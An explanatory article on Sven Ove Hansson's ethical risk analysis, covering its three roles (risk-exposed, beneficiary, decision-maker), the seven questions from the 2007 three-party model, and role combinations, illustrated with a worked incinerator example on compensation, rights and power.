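# Sven Ove Hansson's ethical risk analysis (eRA)

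## What technical risk analysis leaves out

Ethical risk analysis (eRA) is a three-step method for finding the ethical problems in a decision about risk. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed it in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2018 to help people who prepare policy decisions. The analyst identifies who may be harmed by an activity, who benefits from it, and who decides whether and how it goes ahead. One person can hold several of these roles, and some combinations deserve suspicion, such as when a company profits from a hazard and also decides how large it will be, while other people live next to it. Hansson meant eRA to accompany technical risk analysis, which estimates the probability and severity of unwanted events.

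This description of eRA is based on the abstract, not the full text, of Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018). It also draws on his other writings and on papers that apply the method.

### Five meanings of "risk"

Outside technical work, "risk" refers rather loosely to a situation in which something bad may happen but need not. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, separates five more precise uses and illustrates all of them with smoking:

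1. An unwanted event that may or may not occur. Lung cancer is a risk that smokers run.
2. The cause of such an event. Smoking is itself a health risk.
3. The probability of such an event. The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%.
4. The statistical expectation value of such events, meaning their probability multiplied by their severity. In this sense the total risk from smoking is higher than that from any other cause that risk analysts have studied.
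5. The fact that somebody decides with known probabilities. Decision theorists call this a decision "under risk", and the choice whether to smoke can count as one, because the probabilities of the diseases are so well known.

Professional risk analysts usually use "risk" to mean the expectation value. They calculate it by multiplying the probability of an event by a number for its severity, often the number of deaths. If several events are possible, they add up the products.

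Some risk analysts regard the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity as the only correct meaning of "risk". *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson 2005) attacks seven beliefs that he thinks have confused experts and policymakers, starting with the belief that "risk" must have a single, well-defined meaning. In a conference talk of the same title, he called attempts to enforce one meaning "linguistic imperialism". The analysts' own professional body, the Society for Risk Analysis (2020), also allows for different perspectives in its glossary, so long as each definition is logical and clear. Hansson was also concerned that people who define "risk" as this product can easily come to treat it as the measure of how serious a danger is, and then of whether people should accept that danger.

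### A unit for comparing reactors with cars

Mathematicians have calculated expectation values since the seventeenth century, but calling them "risk" is much more recent. Hansson's entry *Risk* in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2007) traces this usage in risk analysis to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the work, which began in 1972. None of the roughly fifty commercial reactors running in the United States had had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity, so Rasmussen's team had no such accidents to count and had to rely on estimates.

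The team also wanted to set reactors beside hazards that people already lived with, and for that it needed a common unit. It chose frequency multiplied by magnitude. For cars, 15 million accidents a year with one death in every 300 accidents came to about 50,000 deaths a year. Spread over 200 million Americans, that was a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 4,000 for each person. The same calculation gives one number to two very different hazards, which the study used as an illustration:

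1 accident a year × 1 death = 1 death a year = 1/10,000 accident a year × 10,000 deaths

Rasmussen's team knew that people do not regard these two hazards as equal, and noted that society tolerates many small accidents better than a single large one. They also knew that averages hide differences between people. Almost three in four of the Americans who died in falls in 1967 were 65 or older, so the average risk of a fatal fall understated the risk for the old and overstated it for everyone else. The team declined to judge whether the risk from reactors was acceptable, leaving that to a broader segment of society. This is more careful than the practice Hansson objects to, but the unit they chose does not take into account who gains from a reactor or who had a say in building it.

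The NRC describes the study as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, a family of techniques engineers use to estimate the chance and consequences of accidents. *Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk* (2018) reports that these techniques, and the definition of risk that goes with them, are now common in transport, energy, construction, the chemical industry, aerospace and finance.

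### What the number omits

Of the myths in Hansson's *Seven Myths of Risk*, the most important for eRA is that a risk's severity equals the probability-weighted average severity of its outcomes. His slides first show a risk assessment with two inputs, probabilities and the values of outcomes, and then add five more: rights, consent, equity, intentions and agency.

If someone risks a life to earn a fortune, most people will judge him very differently depending on whether the life is his own or another person's, even if the probability and severity of death are the same. Intention also matters. Hansson compares throwing a brick from a high building at a person below with throwing it without first checking whether anyone is there. Even if bad aim in the first case and a crowded street in the second made a hit equally likely, the two acts would be morally different.

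Minimizing expected deaths ignores equity in how risk is distributed. Suppose the choice is between exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, so the rule favors exposing the one person to almost certain death. Someone can accept these figures and still prefer to spread the risk. Hansson adds that people have a right not to be exposed to any risk by others, though stronger reasons can override it.

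In Hansson's account, people take risks, run them or impose them on others; risks do not simply exist. He describes the long quarrel over nuclear power as a clash between a noun and a verb. Supporters argued about the size of "a risk", while opponents objected to "risking" an improbable catastrophe. If he is right, teaching the public more about probabilities would not have ended the quarrel.

Defenders of technical risk analysis can account for consent by describing outcomes more fully, for example by counting "a death to which the victim had not consented" as worse than "a death". Hansson accepts that outcomes can include violated rights and even bad intentions, but he argues that the wrong in taking a risk is not a property of any outcome. If a thrown brick lands on an empty pavement, nothing bad has happened, but the thrower has still done something wrong. A defender could add "somebody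 endangered the public" to the outcome as well. The calculation would then work, but only after somebody had decided how bad it is to endanger people in that way. This moves the ethical question to an earlier stage of the analysis, where it is harder to see.

Two further myths on Hansson's list follow from this one. The first is that decisions on risk should weigh total risks against total benefits, which lets a gain to one person cancel a danger to another. The second is that experts should decide. This looks much weaker once consent and fairness count, because calculating probabilities gives nobody special authority on those. Hansson also points out that experts have been wrong before. For a layperson, the chance that they are wrong again may be the largest part of the danger.

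The last two myths are that risk assessments should rest only on well-established scientific facts and that scientists will find any serious risk they look for. Hansson disputes the second with a rough calculation. Epidemiologists can reliably detect an increase of about a tenth in how often a disease occurs. For a disease that kills one person in ten, such as coronary disease, that increase means one extra death per hundred people exposed. Proposed thresholds for a negligible risk are usually 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. A substance could therefore kill far more people than anyone would knowingly accept without epidemiologists detecting the effect. Asking who benefits and who decides will not supply the evidence that technical analysis lacks here. Hansson's remedies are better knowledge of how substances do harm, and safety margins.

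### The case for a single number

Hansson grants that the standard approach is simple and practical. A common measure lets a regulator compare a dam with a chemical plant and apply the same test to both. It also counts every death equally. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), a paper on automated vehicles, objects that the people involved do not benefit equally from the risk, though it concedes that counting deaths equally seems fair at first.

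Hansson himself also sets out an argument from the long run. Suppose a region can expect 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance variations largely cancel out, and about 100 more people will actually die each year if seat belts are optional. So anyone who wants fewer deaths should minimize the expected number.

The argument is weaker for rare events. Suppose one option carries a 0.001 probability of an accident that kills fifty people, and another carries a 0.1 probability of an accident that kills one. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, but if the choice comes up only once, nobody can know which option will kill fewer people. A regulator can partly solve this problem by applying one rule to a large group of decisions, such as those about all the safety equipment in cars. But somebody has to choose the groups,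 and that choice affects the results. Protecting workers against radiation may get one priority when grouped with other radiation problems and another when grouped with other workplace problems. Some harms, such as a nuclear war, are too large to average out in any group.

Hansson's hardest case is a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 0.9 probability of dying in an explosion, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbors to a 0.001 probability of death each. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10. Hansson says that a rational person may refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. But the difference of about nine expected deaths is a weighty consideration, and the manager would not know about it without the calculation. Hansson claims only that rationality does not require the manager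 to minimize expected deaths, so the difference can still matter to the decision.

Hansson's case is weaker against the remaining myth, that all sectors of society should decide on risk reduction by the same standards. He calls the idea a "technocratic dream" and argues that railway safety, mammography and workplace safety are each tied to other concerns in their own sectors. They are, but a government with one budget still has to divide it among them. If it refuses to compare them, it may spend a great deal to save one life in one sector and let several people die in another whose deaths could have been prevented cheaply. A common measure allows that comparison in a way that no analysis of roles can.

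### From the three-party model to eRA

Hansson had already called for an "ethical risk analysis" that respects the individual person in his talk on the seven myths. His doctoral student Hélène Hermansson (2005) likewise criticized what she called the Standard Model, in which a risk is acceptable if total benefit exceeds total cost, because it cannot protect individuals from unfair exposure. In 2007 she and Hansson published the three-party model, the forerunner of eRA. It has the same three roles, the risk-exposed, the beneficiary and the decision-maker, and seven questions about how they relate.

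Ten years later Hansson edited a textbook of methods, *The Ethics of Technology* (2017). KTH announced that it included his text on "ethical risk assessment", but in the bookseller Hugendubel's contents list the chapter is titled "Ethical risk analysis" and appears in a part called "Tools". The article in *Risk Analysis* came out online in February 2018 and then in the September issue. Later writers have not distinguished between the two names. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, use "eRA" for "ethical Risk Assessment", by which they chiefly mean the 2007 model with its seven questions. Hansson has continued to recommend the method, presenting it alongside ethical checklists and ethical matrices in his chapter *Ethics and technology assessment* (2024).

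The 2018 version gives the analyst an order of work:

1. Identify the people concerned and sort them into the risk-exposed, the beneficiaries and the decision-makers, allowing for people who hold more than one role.
2. Classify the roles and role combinations in more detail, and pick out the combinations that are ethically problematic.
3. Deliberate further on those problems, above all by weighing risks and benefits for each individual and by examining distribution, rights and power, and consider secondary roles such as those of experts and journalists.

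Hansson writes in his abstract that an eRA should "supplement, not replace" a traditional risk analysis. A list of who is exposed is of little use without an estimate of what they are exposed to and how likely it is. In *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, a study of blockchain services, Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025) use existing security frameworks to identify what can go wrong, then use eRA to examine whom each failure would hurt and who could have prevented it. They call the results of security analysis necessary but not sufficient for an ethical assessment.

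However, Hansson wants more than a supplement to technical risk analysis. In 2004 he contrasted the risk analysts' rule, that a risk is acceptable if total benefits outweigh total risks, with his own rule that one must justify exposing each particular person. The two rules can't both be the test of acceptability, since a project can pass the first and fail the second. The two positions are compatible only if technical analysis is still used to estimate risks but no longer to decide whether they are acceptable. Rasmussen's team made that distinction between estimating and deciding in 1975, but it is easy to overlook in a field where, as Rozell (2018) observed in *The Ethical Foundations of Risk Analysis*, people rarely discuss openly the values that underlie their accepted methods.

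## The three roles and the seven questions about them

In the first step of an eRA, the analyst assigns three roles, which Hansson calls "distinct but compatible". Someone who drives to work through a town has all three, because the driver decides to make the trip, gains from it and may die in a crash. A child walking along the same road faces some of the danger but neither decides on the trip nor gains from it.

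### Sorting people into roles

Ishmaev and colleagues carried out this step for rollups, services that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain more cheaply than Ethereum can by itself. They sorted ten groups, including these five:

| Group | Risk-exposed | Beneficiary | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| End users | yes | yes | no |
| Independent validators | yes | limited or no | no |
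| Rollup operators | indirectly | yes | yes |
| Core developers | indirectly or no | indirectly or no | yes |
| Independent provers | indirectly or no | yes | no |

Validators check the operators' records and challenge false ones. Provers earn fees for producing cryptographic proofs that the records are correct.

The sorting is meant to be purely descriptive, but it takes judgment. Of the ten groups, only the two consisting of users got a plain yes or no in all three columns. Job titles also don't reliably show who decides. Companies that sell ready-made rollups to operators make important decisions just by choosing the default settings, such as one that restricts how users can escape in an emergency. Some projects are officially governed collectively, but a small group makes the decisions, so an analyst who relied on the official description would wrongly count ordinary users as decision-makers.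 A group can also be too broad, as with "end users", which covers both a person making one payment and a developer whose whole business runs on the service.

### Seven questions

Hermansson and Hansson's three-party model of 2007 takes the roles two at a time and asks what is morally at stake between them. Slightly reworded from the list in Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, its seven questions are:

1. How far do the risk-exposed benefit from their exposure?
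2. Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair?
3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?
4. How far do the people who run the risk decide on it?
5. Do the risk-exposed have access to all relevant information about it?
6. Are there risk-exposed people whom nobody can inform or include in the decision?
7. Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure?

The first three questions are about distribution, the next three about consent, and the last about the decision-maker's responsibility. Hermansson and Hansson used examples from the railway sector to show how they bring out the ethical features of a problem.

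It is not obvious how the seven questions relate to the 2018 method. Hansson's abstract does not mention them. Ishmaev and colleagues work through the three steps without them, while Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand rely on them. Both approaches seem workable, since the questions apply only after people have been sorted into roles, and they overlap with much of the deliberation in the third step. But the abstract gives no reason to think that an eRA has to answer all seven.

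### Distribution

One question is how far the risk-exposed benefit from their exposure. It distinguishes people who face a danger partly for their own sake from people who face it for others. Hansson gives the example of a polluting industry in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the total health risks. The neighbors bear all the health risks but get a much smaller share of the benefits. *Understanding the human dimensions of a sustainable energy transition* describes a milder case, in which people near a wind farm put up with the noise and the view while the whole country, or the world, shares the benefits.

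Critics often accuse people who oppose such projects of a "not in my back yard" (NIMBY) attitude, which they consider egoistic and irrational because these people want the facility as long as somebody else hosts it. Hermansson replies in *The Ethics of NIMBY Conflicts* that the accusation rests on the same weighing of total benefit against total cost that she criticized in the Standard Model. A neighbor who gets most of the pollution and little of the income has a reason to object even if the country as a whole benefits.

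The question covers the extent of the benefit because a trivial benefit should count for little. Ishmaev and colleagues point out that a rollup user who saves a little on one transaction but faces a small chance of a large loss is in nearly the same position as someone who gains nothing.

Deciding which benefits belong to which exposure is harder. A stranger's driving puts you in some danger and is of no use to you, but if everyone is allowed to drive, you are too, and the arrangement as a whole may well be good for you. Hansson extends this to factories. Suppose you live near a factory that makes product A, which you never use, and you use product B, which comes from a factory far away. Someone living near that second factory uses A and not B. Neither of you benefits from the factory that pollutes your own air, but both of you may benefit from the two factories taken together. The answer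 therefore depends on how widely the analyst defines the activity, and a wide enough definition makes it easy to claim that everyone benefits from everything.

Even when everyone benefits, the distribution may be unfair. Hansson imagines a society with two classes of workers. The higher class leads a protected life, while the lower class does the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He argues that people who face risks have a right to a fair share of the advantages, which the lower class does not get.

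The seven questions do not define a fair share, so the analyst also needs a theory of justice, and these theories differ. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand use the economist Amartya Sen's approach, which judges a distribution by what people are actually able to do and be, and ask whether everyone has enough opportunity to flourish. *Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk* defends a prioritarian theory, which gives extra weight to the interests of the worse off, and also considers people's responsibility for their situation. Someone using Sen's approach in this way might accept the two-class society once the lower class had enough health and income for a decent life. A prioritarian would still see a strong case for shifting some of the danger to the higher class, though perhaps a weaker one if the workers had turned down safer jobs.

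According to Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, Hermansson and Hansson reply that the list is open to additions and corrections, and that what counts as fair depends on which moral theory the user chooses. This is reasonable for a tool meant for many agencies, since a list with one theory built in would be useless to anyone who rejected that theory. But it means two competent analysts can give opposite answers about the same factory without either making a mistake. Readers of an eRA can't tell what "unfair" means in it unless the analyst names the theory.

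### Compensation and the charge of bribery

An unfair distribution can be improved in several ways. For example, engineers can reduce the burden by making wind turbines quieter, or developers can leave the burden as it is and add a benefit, such as a local fund that lowers energy bills. Many people find the second approach acceptable in principle. In *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, a survey by the Swiss polling institute gfs.bern, 71% agreed that the region hosting the repository should get a reward as long as it was not excessive. About half also thought that lower property values and trouble selling farm products were likely. Paying for such losses looks much like paying for any other damage.

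But compensation can also look like a bribe, an objection that Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand take up from earlier writers. They suggest offering something in kind, or social benefits, instead of money. There is some evidence that offering money can backfire. *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017) reports a large randomized experiment in Germany, in which offering compensation to the community made no difference to acceptance of new power lines, and offering it to individuals reduced acceptance. One possible explanation in the paper is that money crowds out people's willingness to support the project for its own sake. Another is that the offer alerts them to harms they had not thought about.

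This is a good reason not to rely on payments to win people over, but it doesn't show that the payments are unfair. The experiment measured acceptance, and a person can deserve compensation for a power line they would rather not have.

The charge of bribery is most serious when the people receiving the offer are poor. The Mescalero Apache of New Mexico proposed to host a storage facility for spent nuclear fuel, and some opponents argued that the money amounted to bribing a poor community. Sachs, in *The Mescalero Apache Indians and Monitored Retrievable Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, agrees that the proposal deserved opposition but calls the bribery arguments "particularly weak" and many of the objections paternalistic. Outsiders who stop a poor community from accepting such an offer make the decision for it and leave it as poor as before, although poverty does make an offer harder to refuse.

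The community's power to refuse therefore matters a great deal. *The role of advanced nuclear reactors and fuel cycles* recommends several practices for choosing reactor sites, including compensation, a right for communities to veto the project within agreed limits, and partial funding for their own technical analyses. A town with a veto and its own experts can treat as part of a bargain a payment that might otherwise be little more than consolation for a decision others have already made.

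### Consent

The people exposed to a risk can have full say in it, some say, or none. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand mention a local community that democratically chooses one type of power plant over another. The residents have then contributed to their own exposure, so the responsibility does not lie wholly with the officials or the company. However, the residents made the choice only as a community, and those who voted for the other plant are exposed to the risk too.

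Hansson argues against requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk, as doctors do before an operation, because almost everything people do puts somebody else at some small risk. If everyone's consent were necessary, you could forbid me to drive in your town and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal. The result would be a "society of stalemates". He has also objected that asking for consent focuses on whether people accept a finished proposal, when they should have helped work out the alternatives. This may be why the question in the 2007 model is how far the exposed decide, which allows for influence short of a veto.

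Individual consent is more realistic when people deal with each other one to one. *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* (Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn, 2016) examines individual consent in the case of nanomaterials, which manufacturers engineer at a minute scale and use in products from sports equipment to shoe polish. At the time, toxicologists had not agreed on the hazards. Workers are among the first to come into contact with a new nanomaterial, followed by consumers who buy the product.

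In medical ethics, informed consent has three components. The threshold component requires the patient to be competent and free from coercion. The information component requires the doctor to disclose the relevant information and the patient to understand it. The consent component requires the patient's decision to amount to a valid authorization. Spruit and colleagues argue that the relationship between the two parties, particularly dependency, personal proximity and shared interests, affects how far people can meet these conditions. A worker who depends on an employer for a wage may have little room to reflect on a risk, and reflection helps little if there is no alternative. If a worker agrees to handle a new powder only to avoid losing the job, the agreement is weak evidence of consent, which an analyst would miss by recording only that the worker had agreed.

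The question about information is separate, because people can have a free choice and still not know what they are choosing. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand count information as relevant if knowing it would affect what a person does or decides about the risk. For example, if a shoe polish contains nanoparticles and its label does not mention them, a customer who freely buys it has not consented to the nanoparticles.

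Spruit and colleagues argue that informed consent is still possible when scientists do not understand a hazard, but that it requires an open discussion of what is and isn't known. They point out that medicine has the same problem. Drugs turn out to have unexpected side effects after they reach the market, and volunteers in clinical trials face even more uncertainty than patients do. I think this is right as far as it goes, since an employer can tell workers that nobody has studied the long-term effects, and that is relevant information.

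The question is weaker than the medical standard in one respect, because it covers access to information but not understanding. A company could meet it by publishing a safety report of several hundred technical pages. Since the list is open to change, an analyst can add a question about whether the people exposed to the risk understand the information they have received.

Some of the risk-exposed can't take part. The clearest case is radioactive waste, which will still be dangerous to people not yet born. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand say the question about such people can be read as a demand to include as many of the exposed as possible, or as a reminder that some will always be missing. On either reading, the analyst can find that future people are at risk and still not know what to do about it.

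One option is to ask what the missing people would agree to. Hermansson has argued that this reasoning should mainly guide decisions about risks to people whom the process cannot include, and that everyone else should take part in an actual dialogue. But Hansson sees a problem with hypothetical consent in general, because there is no single rule for decisions under risk that everyone would follow. A future person who cared only about the worst possible outcome might reject a repository that another would accept because a leak was so unlikely. The analyst has to choose between these imagined people, and the choice may decide the result. It is probably safer to admit that consent is unavailable and demand stronger protection instead. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand similarly call for high operating standards to protect people who cannot speak for themselves.

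### Responsibility

The last question is whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure to risk. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand treat it as a test of trustworthiness, because decision-makers who benefit may lose credibility, and the public may not cooperate with their later policies. For example, the owner of a factory that handles nanomaterials might save money by not installing better ventilation, while the workers breathe more dust. If the owner says the present ventilation is good enough, the workers have a reason to want a second opinion.

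A decision-maker who benefits from other people's exposure to risk has a conflict of interest, but the decision is not necessarily wrong. Nearly every employer gains from work that carries some risk, and a surgeon earns a fee from operations that may kill the patient. How much the conflict matters depends on the answers to the other questions. The surgeon's patient expects to benefit, has received an explanation and can refuse, while a factory worker may lack all three.

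A no does not rule out bias either. An official who gains nothing from a project but would be blamed for any accident has an incentive to forbid it, even when the people exposed want it and would benefit. The question misses this bias because it covers only gains from exposure.

The question of whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure also doesn't cover whether the decision-maker runs the risk. An owner who works on the factory floor every day profits from the workers' exposure just as an absent owner does, but has a much stronger personal reason to fix the ventilation. To see that difference, the analyst has to check which roles each owner combines.

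## Role combinations and the ethical deliberation that follows

The second step of an eRA examines which roles each person or group holds at the same time. Anyone may or may not hold each of the three roles, which makes eight possibilities. Leaving out people who hold none gives seven role combinations:

| Roles held | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk-exposed only | A child walking beside a busy road |
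| Beneficiary only | A distant customer of a polluting factory |
| Decision-maker only | An official who licenses a plant in another region |
| Risk-exposed and beneficiary | A factory worker with no say in safety |
| Risk-exposed and decision-maker | Somebody who donates a kidney to a stranger |
| Beneficiary and decision-maker | A factory owner who lives far away |
| All three | A driver on the way to work |

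Ishmaev and colleagues draw these combinations as numbered fields in a diagram adapted from Hansson's article, and single out two as ethically problematic. Field 2 contains people who decide and benefit without comparable exposure. They gain from a larger risk and lose little if it goes wrong, so they have an incentive to take more risk than the people who bear it would want. Accountability also suffers, because those who are harmed by a bad decision can't change it. Field 7 contains people who are only exposed. Their rights are the concern, because others have imposed a risk on them and left them no recourse.

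Both judgments depend on degree. Ishmaev and colleagues' table for the first step lists rollup operators as indirectly exposed, so strictly speaking they hold all three roles. The analysis still puts them in field 2 because users bear the largest losses. It also puts many users in field 7, although the table counts them as beneficiaries. An analyst who recorded only whether each role applied, and not to what degree, could easily have missed both problems.

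Two other fields raise milder concerns. People in field 4 are exposed and benefit but do not decide. If their benefits clearly exceed their risks, the arrangement may be good for them, but the procedure is still deficient because someone else decided for them. People in field 1 only benefit, which raises the question of how far some people may profit from risks that others bear, even if they do no direct harm themselves. Ishmaev and colleagues find few clear cases of this among rollups, and independent provers come closest.

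A problematic combination of roles is a reason to look further, but it does not settle whether the risk is acceptable. For example, a speeding ambulance endangers pedestrians who have no say in its route and do not need it that day, yet few of them would want to abolish ambulances.

### Weighing everyone together or one at a time

Hansson names four analyses for the closer examination in the third step: individual risk-benefit weighing, distributional analysis, rights analysis and power analysis.

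Suppose a cooperative with 100,000 members owns a waste incinerator. It saves each member $20 a year, and the members decide together how to run it. They live too far away for the fumes to reach them. The 1,000 people who live next to the incinerator gain nothing from it and have no vote, and the fumes give each of them a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying each year. The members are in field 2 and the neighbors are in field 7.

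Comparing the savings with the deaths requires a price for risk. Hansson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the usual method to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 1950 the US Air Force objected to a RAND report that had left the deaths of aircrew out of its calculations, which had the same effect as valuing their lives at zero. Thomas Schelling, who worked at RAND, later proposed deriving the value of a life from the risks people accept for money. If someone would accept a death risk of 1 in 10,000 for $400, the implied value is 10,000 × $400, or $4 million. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. With a value of $10 million, the cooperative's yearly figures are:

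- Benefits: 100,000 × $20 = $2,000,000
- Risks: 1,000 × 1/100,000 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

The benefits are twenty times the risks. But each neighbor gains nothing and bears a risk worth $100.

Whether the incinerator passes therefore depends on how the analyst does the weighing, and Hansson's *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004) distinguishes two ways. Collectivist weighing accepts an option if the sum of everyone's benefits outweighs the sum of everyone's risks. Individualist weighing compares risks and benefits separately for each exposed person, and accepts the option only if each person's own benefits outweigh that person's own risks. If *b* stands for a person's benefit and *r* for the same person's risk, both in dollars, the two tests are:

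- Collectivist: the sum of all *b* is greater than the sum of all *r*.
- Individualist: *b* is greater than *r* for every exposed person.

Anything that passes the individualist test also passes the collectivist one, as long as nobody else loses. The reverse does not hold, as the incinerator example shows.

Conventional risk analysis uses collectivist weighing, while ethical appraisals of clinical trials use individualist weighing. So one of the neighbors would be better protected as a volunteer in a drug trial than she is from the cooperative's fumes, even though she could decline to join the trial. *Weighing Risks and Benefits* attributes the difference to traditional habits of thought and social relations, since nobody seems to have chosen the two standards by comparing the reasons for each. Hansson doubts that they rest on any consistent set of principles.

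The individualist test is demanding. Without a remedy, it would require closing an incinerator worth $2 million a year because of a risk expected to kill about one neighbor per century. But the members could cover the neighbors' losses with a twentieth of their gains, so the test supports compensating the neighbors before it supports closing the plant.

### What $100 repairs

Paying each neighbor $100 a year would cost the cooperative $100,000, or $1 per member, and leave each member $19 better off. The neighbors would only break even, so the incinerator would still fail the individualist test, which requires benefits to outweigh risks. Paying each neighbor $101 would be enough to pass it.

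Distributional analysis also covers how people share the surplus left after compensation. Once each neighbor has been paid $100, the members keep the whole surplus of $1.9 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that risk-benefit analysis often leaves out distribution even though analysts could quantify it. Dividing this surplus equally among all 101,000 people would give each of them about $18.81, so each neighbor would receive roughly $119 in total. This would cost each member about 19 cents more than the compensation alone. Equal shares are only one idea of fairness, but the cooperative would need to justify refusing to pay the extra 19 cents per member.

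Even $119 would not suit everyone. The risk of 1 in 100,000 is an average, and a neighbor with weak lungs may face several times as much. People also differ in how much money they would want for the same risk. If the cooperative asked each neighbor to name a price, the poorest would probably name the lowest. Estimates based on what people will pay give more influence to those with more money, though analysts can adjust such figures for income.

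The yearly payments also compensate for the risk, not for a death. If the fumes kill someone in the thirtieth year, the family will have received a few thousand dollars for a loss valued at $10 million in the calculation. The cooperative may well owe them damages on top of those payments.

### The right not to be exposed to risk

Rights analysis moves from what the neighbors should receive to whether the cooperative may expose them to risk at all. Hansson defends a right not to be exposed by others to a risk of damage to health or property. This right is prima facie, meaning that it holds unless something overrides it.

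Without that qualification, the right would forbid driving and much else in ordinary life, just as a requirement of universal consent would. Hansson uses an argument from the philosopher Robert Nozick to reject solving this problem by ignoring risks below a certain probability. In a tradition where stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, there is no minimum size for a harm, and so no grounds for a minimum probability either, unless they come from outside the theory of rights.

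Hansson instead asks when somebody may override the right, which he calls the exemption problem. He reaches his answer by correcting a series of rules, each of which states what would justify exposing a person to a risk:

1. A greater benefit to anyone at all. This lets one person's gain pay for another person's danger.
2. A greater benefit to the exposed person herself. This would stop all car traffic and nearly all technology.
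3. Either such a benefit, or a system in which several people face the same risk and she gains from the system overall. This permits driving, because she may drive too, but it allows people to trade only like for like.
4. A social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This also permits exchanges of different risks, such as those between the neighbors of the factories that make products A and B.
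5. An *equitable* social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The added word rules out the society with two classes of workers.

Hansson calls the fifth rule a preliminary proposal. It answers the objection about driving without denying that pedestrians have a right against drivers. He also insists that the system overrides the right without cancelling it. A driver therefore presumably still owes pedestrians something, such as keeping the danger as low as is reasonable.

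On its own, the incinerator fails the fifth rule because it gives the neighbors no advantage. But the rule applies to a whole system, so the analyst would have to find out whether the two groups are exchanging risks on fair terms. They may be if, for example, the neighbors get cheap electricity from a power station whose smoke drifts over the members' houses.

In the two-class example, the standard of comparison is life outside society, and by that standard almost any society works to everyone's advantage. Whether a system satisfies the rule therefore depends mostly on whether it is "equitable", and Hansson leaves the details of this fairness requirement open. In his encyclopedia entry, he adds one possible detail, that the system should remove or compensate for social inequalities caused by disease and disability.

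Another approach also gives a right to the person who creates the risk. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reasons, and also a right, within limits, to act in ways that impose risks on others. A kind of risk needs a special justification if generally permitting it would damage the well-being of those affected too much. People may generally impose it if a general prohibition would restrict their freedom too much. Driving may belong to this second group, which would make it easier to defend than under Hansson's rule, because the driver wouldn't first have to show that the system benefits each pedestrian.

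Another puzzle is how a risk that never turns into harm can infringe anybody's rights. Steigleder discusses the legal philosopher Stephen Perry's argument that a risk is not itself a harm. Suppose that a toxin in the air makes a quarter of exposed workers ill. If the world is deterministic, each worker's body either has the features that lead to illness or lacks them. The 25% figure describes the group and our ignorance, and doesn't affect what happens to any one worker. Perry still thinks that imposing a risk can infringe rights, because people have an interest in the security of their basic interests as well as in those interests themselves. On that view, the cooperative can wrong a neighbor who never becomes ill.

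Philosophers have not agreed on how to formulate the right against risk imposition. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) argues that earlier attempts focused too much on the nature of rights and too little on the nature of risk. It distinguishes risk as probability from risk as normalcy, which is roughly how abnormal it would be for the harm to happen. An analyst who adopted the normalcy view could no longer infer the strength of the neighbors' claim from the figure of 1 in 100,000.

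### Consent and power

Compensation is not consent. If the cooperative mails each neighbor a check, the neighbors have not agreed to the incinerator, and cashing the check shows only that they would rather have the money than not. Asking first would be better, but if 950 neighbors accepted and 50 refused, the cooperative would have to decide whether those 50 could close the incinerator. Hansson's objection to individual vetoes suggests that they could not, at least not automatically. Their refusal would still be a reason to look for another site or a cleaner process.

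Power analysis covers who can change the risk after an agreement is made. In their power analysis, Ishmaev and colleagues look for small groups that can act alone and for checks on what those groups do. In the example, the members could vote next year to burn twice as much waste or to stop the payments. The neighbors would have no say in either decision, however generous the first payment had been.

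Membership would make the neighbors decision-makers in name, but they would hold about 1% of the votes and could be outvoted every time. A binding contract, a veto over any increase in emissions, or the right to appoint their own inspector would do more for them.

The philosophers Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm make a similar point with one of the nine criteria for acceptable risk that van de Poel (2025) compares in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*. Their criterion requires that imposing a risk should not give anyone arbitrary power over which safe options the exposed person can choose from. A neighbor who can't afford to move has only the safe options that the members leave her, even if they always treat her well.

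### Experts and journalists

The third step also covers the subsidiary roles of experts and journalists, but Hansson does not specify in the abstract what to ask about them. The example suggests asking whether the expert's risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 is accurate, since the neighbors' compensation is based on it. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, each neighbor loses $1,000 a year and the payment covers only a tenth of that. The collectivist test would not reveal the mistake, because the total benefit of $2 million would still exceed the total loss of $1 million.

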